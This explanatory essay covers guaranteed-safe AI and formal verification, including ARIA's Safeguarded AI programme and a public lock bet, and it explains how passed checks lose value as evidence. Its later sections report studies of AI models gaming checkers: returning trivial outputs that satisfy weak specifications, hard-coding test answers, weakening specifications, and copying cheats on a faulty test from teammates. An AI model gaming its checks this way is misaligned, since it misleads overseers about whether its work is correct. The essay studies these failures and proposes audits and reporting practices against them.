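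Critics add that a modest limit on the probability of failure isn't enough when one failure could be catastrophic. For example, a 1% chance that a DNA synthesis machine will make a deadly virus is far too high. It is also hard to give a meaningful value for q when someone is trying to break the system, because an attacker's actions aren't random.

Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. But most bridge designers want their bridge to stand. An engineer who wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that follows all the rules and still has a fatal weakness. Omohundro accepts that current engineering rules are unlikely to withstand such an adversary, and wants proofs that cover every action available to a stated class of attackers. Someone would still have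 to make sure that this class includes the attackers the system actually faces.

### When the model stops fitting

A model of a system's environment can be accurate when engineers install the system and become wrong later, because doors wear out, people change their habits, and attackers invent new methods. AI systems also change the conditions in which people use them, so Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume such changes will happen.

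Ammann proposes to check the model's assumptions while the system runs. In the fridge example, x can never exceed 0.5 according to the original model, so a reading of 0.6 means that something is wrong, assuming the thermometer is accurate. With the door ajar, x reaches 0.6 after about 9 minutes and would take another 66 minutes to reach 1. If a backup system doubles the strength of the cooling at that point, the temperature stays at 0.6.

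The backup works because the fridge warms slowly. If a faulty heater raised d to 10, x would go from 0.5 to 1 in just over 3 minutes, and doubling the cooling would not stop it. So an engineer who wants to prove that the monitored fridge is safe must still assume some limit on how bad the fault can be. The improvement is that this limit can be much looser than the original one.

Monitoring also requires a measurable sign of trouble and an effective response to it. A thermometer can detect overheating, and extra cooling can correct it. It is much less clear what a monitor should measure to detect a chatbot gradually persuading someone to do something harmful, or what the backup system should then do.

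### Proving things about what AI writes

Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would make verification easier, but the conclusions would be about a different system.

Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is to verify what the network writes. In another talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compares this to asking an expert for a new way to fly a rocket to a space station, then having the expert write a program and verifying it rather than putting the expert at the controls. In Tegmark's tests, AI systems given a specification wrote both a program and its proof in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures are now old, and Claude Opus 5.5's results on VeriContest showed that finding proofs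 for short programs is no longer the main obstacle.

Some skills are hard to turn into a program with a short specification. Giving good advice to a friend, for example, has no clear definition the way adding two numbers does. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger fraction of what they have learned into code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs will match neural networks at the tasks networks do best, in which case companies will have a strong reason to use the networks directly.

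Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that a tool can too easily become an agent. Somebody can ask it for the best next action, send the answer to a robot, and repeat. A proof that the tool's code is correct would not stop them. Tegmark and Omohundro would also require the robot's hardware to check each action, so the dispute is again about whether anybody can specify which actions are harmful.

### A bet about a lock

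One disagreement about these methods led to a public bet. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would succeed. A co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, apparently Goldhaber, accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

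Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified lock design and built at least three locks that match it. The lock must allow at least a thousand different keys, and experts must be able to study the design before trying to pick a lock. If the locks exist, the experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if they succeed and loses if they make a credible attempt and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, both sides give half their stakes to charity.

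The bet tests the specification as well as the proof. Participants asked whether picking would include using a surprising mechanical device, or an electronic key that changes shape as it senses the lock. Omohundro replied that any security proof applies to a stated class of attackers, and suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it. Ordinary locks combine the two, which gives a lockpicker clues about the right key.

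The person who accepted the bet later put their chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. At these stakes, a 9% chance is enough to break even, so accepting the bet did not require much confidence. If the 2026 deadline passes without a lock, Hatfield-Dodds will have been right about what people would build in that time, but the result will be weaker evidence about whether such a lock is possible, since few people seem to have tried to build one.

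### What the British programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was supposed to run the largest test of guaranteed safe AI. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to use AI with mathematical guarantees in physical systems such as power grids. Success was meant to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

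In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because AI was improving faster than expected and general-purpose models would probably soon have the abilities the phase was meant to develop. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to tools for writing and checking formal models.

The programme then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This is a serious problem for the gatekeeper plan, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the gatekeeper. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme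 now aims mainly to make society more resilient to attacks.

These reasons concern politics and the speed of AI progress, not a failed proof. But because of the decision, the programme has done less to test its most ambitious claim, that such guarantees can work for AI in complicated physical systems. Some of the earlier projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

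By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA also invited teams to attack verified components. Such attacks can reveal false assumptions that a proof checker would accept.

Ammann expects people to spend more time on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. Another problem, which the plan treats as unsolved, is showing that a proof applies to the system actually in use. A buyer might receive a valid proof about one DNA machine but be given a different machine, or the right machine after someone has altered it.

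### From a safe component to a safe system

The strongest evidence for these proposals comes from components with narrow specifications. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by security experts. The attacks were on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. The proofs covered the software's behaviour, so they did not rule out a helicopter crash.

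A claim about the effects of an AI system needs further support, even if the proof about each component is valid:

| Component | What a proof could establish, if its model is right | What a claim of safety also needs |
|---|---|---|
| DNA machine | it makes only signed sequences | the people who sign can recognise dangerous sequences, and attackers have no other machine |
| AI chip | it runs only programs that meet a specification | the specification excludes harmful programs, and attackers have no other chips |
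| Firewall | it lets through only messages that follow its rules | messages that follow the rules are harmless |
| Fridge controller | the temperature stays within 0.5 degrees of the target | the target is right for the medicine |

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) describes cybersecurity as "swiss cheese even if an individual module is in some sense cheddar". For example, an attacker who cannot get through the firewall may persuade an employee to send the data out. The firewall is still worth having, and proving it correct can give its owner good reason to look for weaknesses elsewhere.

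Omohundro wants manufacturers of self-driving cars to provide machine-checkable certificates at every level, from the chips and operating system to the AI and the society around it, but acknowledges that the AI and social levels are harder. At the lower levels, engineers can already prove that a program stays within its memory. So far, evidence about whether a driver will pay attention when the car signals for help has to come from observing drivers.

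## What acceptance rates measure when producers aim at the checker

Even when a passed check does not prove that an output is right, it is evidence, and a short calculation gives its strength.

### The strength of a passed check

Suppose a producer supplies 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are correct in the sense its users mean. The checker accepts all 600, and also 10% of the 400 wrong ones. It therefore accepts 640 outputs, of which 93.75% are correct.

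Now suppose the producer learns to get 60% of its wrong outputs accepted:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 240 |
| Acceptance rate | 64% | 84% |
| Correct outputs among those accepted | 93.75% | 71.4% |

The acceptance rate has risen by 20 percentage points, but the producer solves no more tasks than before. An accepted output now has a 29% chance of being wrong, up from 6%.

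Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives the general formula. The odds of correctness are the number of correct outputs divided by the number of wrong ones. Then:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of correct outputs accepted ÷ share of wrong outputs accepted)

The ratio in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. In the example, the odds before the check are 600/400 = 1.5. The ratio is at first 1/0.1 = 10, so the odds after acceptance are 15. It later falls to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which gives odds of 2.5. If the ratio were 1, acceptance would provide no evidence.

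The share of correct outputs going into the check also matters. If only 100 of the 1,000 outputs were correct, a checker with a ratio of 10 would accept all 100 along with 90 wrong ones, so 53% of accepted outputs would be correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges, noting that the share of their approvals that are correct can change when only the producer changes.

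A second checker helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In that case, it would accept only 4 of the 40 wrong outputs that the first accepted, and 99.3% of the outputs that passed both checks would be correct. If it misses the same kinds of errors as the first, it may accept all 40.

When a producer aims for acceptance, Aksu uses the highest share of wrong outputs that any producer could get past the checker. For a sound proof checker, this share is zero if "wrong" means the formal statement is false. If "wrong" means the output is not what the user wanted, the share depends on the specification and can be high.

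### How selection and training weaken the evidence

Retrying alone can produce a drop like the one in the table. Suppose the producer cannot solve the 400 remaining tasks but can retry after each rejection, and each wrong attempt has an independent 10% chance of acceptance. Within nine attempts, the checker will accept a wrong output for about 61% of those tasks (1 − 0.9⁹).

Choosing the best-scoring candidate has a similar effect. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), software generated N candidates and kept the one that a learned checker scored highest. True quality peaked near N = 512, then fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, although the checker's scores kept rising. With a sound checker that executed the candidates, quality kept improving as N increased and reached 0.83.

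Training also changes the producer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a language model gives several answers to a task, a checker marks each one, and the training procedure makes accepted answers more likely in future. Right and wrong answers get the same reward if the checker accepts both, so training tends to favour whichever kind the model can produce more easily, and errors become concentrated in whatever the checker does not test.

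Researchers call it reward hacking when the score used in training rises while performance on the real task falls. This can happen without deceit, despite the name. The producer that retried nine times, for example, had no plan and no knowledge of the checker.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that nobody can tell from the checker's verdicts alone whether some accepted answers are wrong. If the checker gives the same verdicts in a world where every accepted answer is right and in a world where some are wrong, training proceeds identically in both and leaves identical records. Telling them apart requires another source of information about correctness, such as a person who examines the answers.

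Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the producer can find an error and exploit it repeatedly. In one study, researchers reversed the checker's verdicts on a random 40% of questions, and the trained model scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. In another, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word, and the model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly.

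### Training with a formal verifier as the reward

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model using Dafny's verdicts as the reward. The model was given specifications for 618 tasks and had to write the code. On 265 other tasks, its average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned a tenth of the full reward, so between 53% and 58% of the trained model's programs must have passed.

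Tan then read some of the programs. One task had a postcondition that only required the result to be non-negative, and the model wrote a program that returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, so the model's program called it. Dafny correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications.

Tan's software also rejected programs that changed the specification or switched off verification. Tan calls a pass without either change a "strict success", but the program that returns 0 also counts as one because its original specification was faulty. Tan examined the outputs for only five tasks, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from weak specifications.

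Tan next used another language model to remove tasks with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications from a larger collection of 2,334. On the remaining 1,149 tasks, the same kind of model reached an average reward of 24.7% at its best and 9.7% at the end of training. Harder tasks probably explain some of the drop. A larger model, which could make four attempts and read Dafny's error messages, finished at 31.1%. Tan's summary presents this as a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two runs used different models, numbers of attempts and scoring methods.

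Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured the effect more directly, on a task where they could calculate the true score. A model had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action by citing the facts that decided the outcome. The training checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones.

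The model learned to cite almost everything, in one case citing eight facts when three were enough. Its score from this checker reached 0.940, but its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two models trained on the true score reached 0.838 and 0.905. In all ten repeat runs, training on the weak checker led to a lower true score than training on the true score, although the size of the difference varied a lot.

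### Coding agents judged by tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the features, as the written specification said users would.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did far worse on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. Large gaps were more common on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size was only a rough predictor.

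One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could join tables or group rows, but it failed when a query required both. Failures like this were much more common than deliberate exploits.

The most extreme exploit was a "compiler" that stored the expected answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of them and none of the hidden tests. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software selected the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

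Zhao and colleagues use the gap as their measure of reward hacking, but tests that combine features may simply be harder. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. The gap is still a useful measure of how much the visible score overstates what a program can do.

Human supervision does not necessarily close the gap between visible and hidden test results. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures were on invalid programs, which it compiled when it should have reported an error. The standard collection had tested only whether valid programs ran correctly.

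Weak tests do not always do lasting harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a small model on the same 250 programming tasks. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, for some copies and from about 100 additional tests per task for the others. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model had already produced the same kinds of error.

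Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a more capable producer might find more weaknesses. Zhang set the main hypotheses and the margin for a meaningful difference before collecting the data, so the study is good evidence that the fall to 71% in the invented example is not inevitable.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that break an explicit rule. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Each programming problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

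When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheating submission marked "accepted", 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating, because the record still showed them a method that worked, whatever its label. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

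The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated.

These results mean that the fraction of wrong outputs a checker accepts can depend on what the producers have seen. A team that measures this fraction with agents working alone could badly underestimate it for agents that share their work.

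Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which also used tests that nobody could pass honestly, stronger models generally cheated more. In Zhao and colleagues' study, where an honest solution always existed, stronger models had smaller gaps. Greater ability seems to help when an honest solution exists, but it doesn't guarantee honesty otherwise. Most of Vaid's experiments began with a planted cheat, so they provide little evidence about how often models start cheating in ordinary work.

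### Remedies and their limits

A specification that the producer cannot edit prevents it from weakening the requirement until its program passes. Lorica (2026) describes in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* how AI agents repeatedly rewrote the compression program lean-zip to make it faster. Lean checked the same theorem after each change, so the agents could not gain speed by losing data. But a fixed specification protects only the requirements it states. Lorica also describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed all its tests, presumably because none of them required the data to survive.

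*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes puzzles that ask a model to find a general rule. The original checker tested only whether the answer labelled the given examples correctly, and trained models began to list the labels instead of finding the rule. A checker that also required the answer to work on logically equivalent versions of the puzzle removed this shortcut. Stricter checking had mixed results in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, where adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 for a database but increased it by 25 points for a compiler.

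**Held-out tests.** Held-out tests revealed most of the failures in *SpecBench*, but they can miss the same errors as the visible tests. *EvilGenie* (2025) found three cases in which an agent used a shortcut that passed both sets. Held-out tests also lose their value if developers keep using them to choose between versions, because they then become another target.

In *Re:Form* (2025), a model wrote specifications for code it was given and earned a reward when Dafny confirmed that the two were consistent. It learned to write weak specifications that were trivially true, so the researchers added a reward for stronger ones.

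Comparing independently written specifications exposed many faults in the CLEVER benchmark and some in VERINA. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) compared 188 AI-written specifications with VERINA's own, found 150 pairs equivalent, and attributed 16 of the remaining differences to faults in the benchmark. Agreement between similar models is weaker evidence. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine AI judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

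A random human audit can supply the information about correctness that the checker's verdicts lack. In the invented example, an audit of 50 randomly chosen accepted outputs would be expected to find about 3 wrong ones before the producer changed and 14 afterwards, so even a small audit would probably reveal the difference. Ruling out rare errors takes a much larger audit, because finding no errors in 50 outputs is still compatible with an error rate of about 6%. Moya and colleagues also used audit results to correct the training. In their experiments, which included a language model, wrong accepted answers became rarer and correct ones more common.

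Audits can mislead if they record only whether the whole answer was right. Suppose a good answer needs correct arithmetic and a correct reading of the question, and the checker tests only the arithmetic. Once the producer rarely makes arithmetic mistakes, most of the remaining failures are misreadings. The checker's scores then predict overall success poorly, even though it still checks arithmetic as well as before.

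*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) warns that retraining the checker on such answers can make it worse, because they contain too few arithmetic mistakes for it to learn from. Auditors should therefore record which requirement each failed answer violated, and keep some old failures for testing the checker.

### What to report beside "verified"

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the producer's own outputs, at both the start and the end of training. A report also needs to describe the task. The best model in the VeriContest tests wrote correct code for nearly every problem, but Xie and colleagues found that every model succeeded on fewer than 7% of problems when it had to write a matching specification, program and proof.

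| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The property checked, who wrote the specification and whether the producer could edit it | acceptance does not establish fidelity to the request, which Vempaty and colleagues measure separately |
| What the producer received and what it had to write | code alone is a much easier task than code, specification and proof |
| The number of attempts per task, and how one was chosen | nine attempts can turn a 10% chance of wrong acceptance into 61% |
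| Whether training or selection used the same checker, and which earlier verdicts the producer saw | either can increase the share of wrong outputs accepted |
| How often the checker wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects this producer's current outputs | error rates from another producer may not apply |
| Results from hidden tests and random human audits, with sample sizes | the checker's own verdicts cannot reveal which accepted outputs are wrong |

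For the producer in the invented example, a report could replace "84% verified" with this: "The checker accepted 840 of 1,000 outputs. The producer had one attempt per task, and the specification was fixed and written by a separate author. The producer was trained with the same checker. A person examined 50 randomly chosen accepted outputs and found 14 wrong."

A reader could then estimate that 72% of the accepted outputs are correct, with a 95% confidence interval from about 58% to 83%. Multiplying this by the 84% acceptance rate gives an estimated 60% of all tasks for which the producer's output was both correct and accepted.
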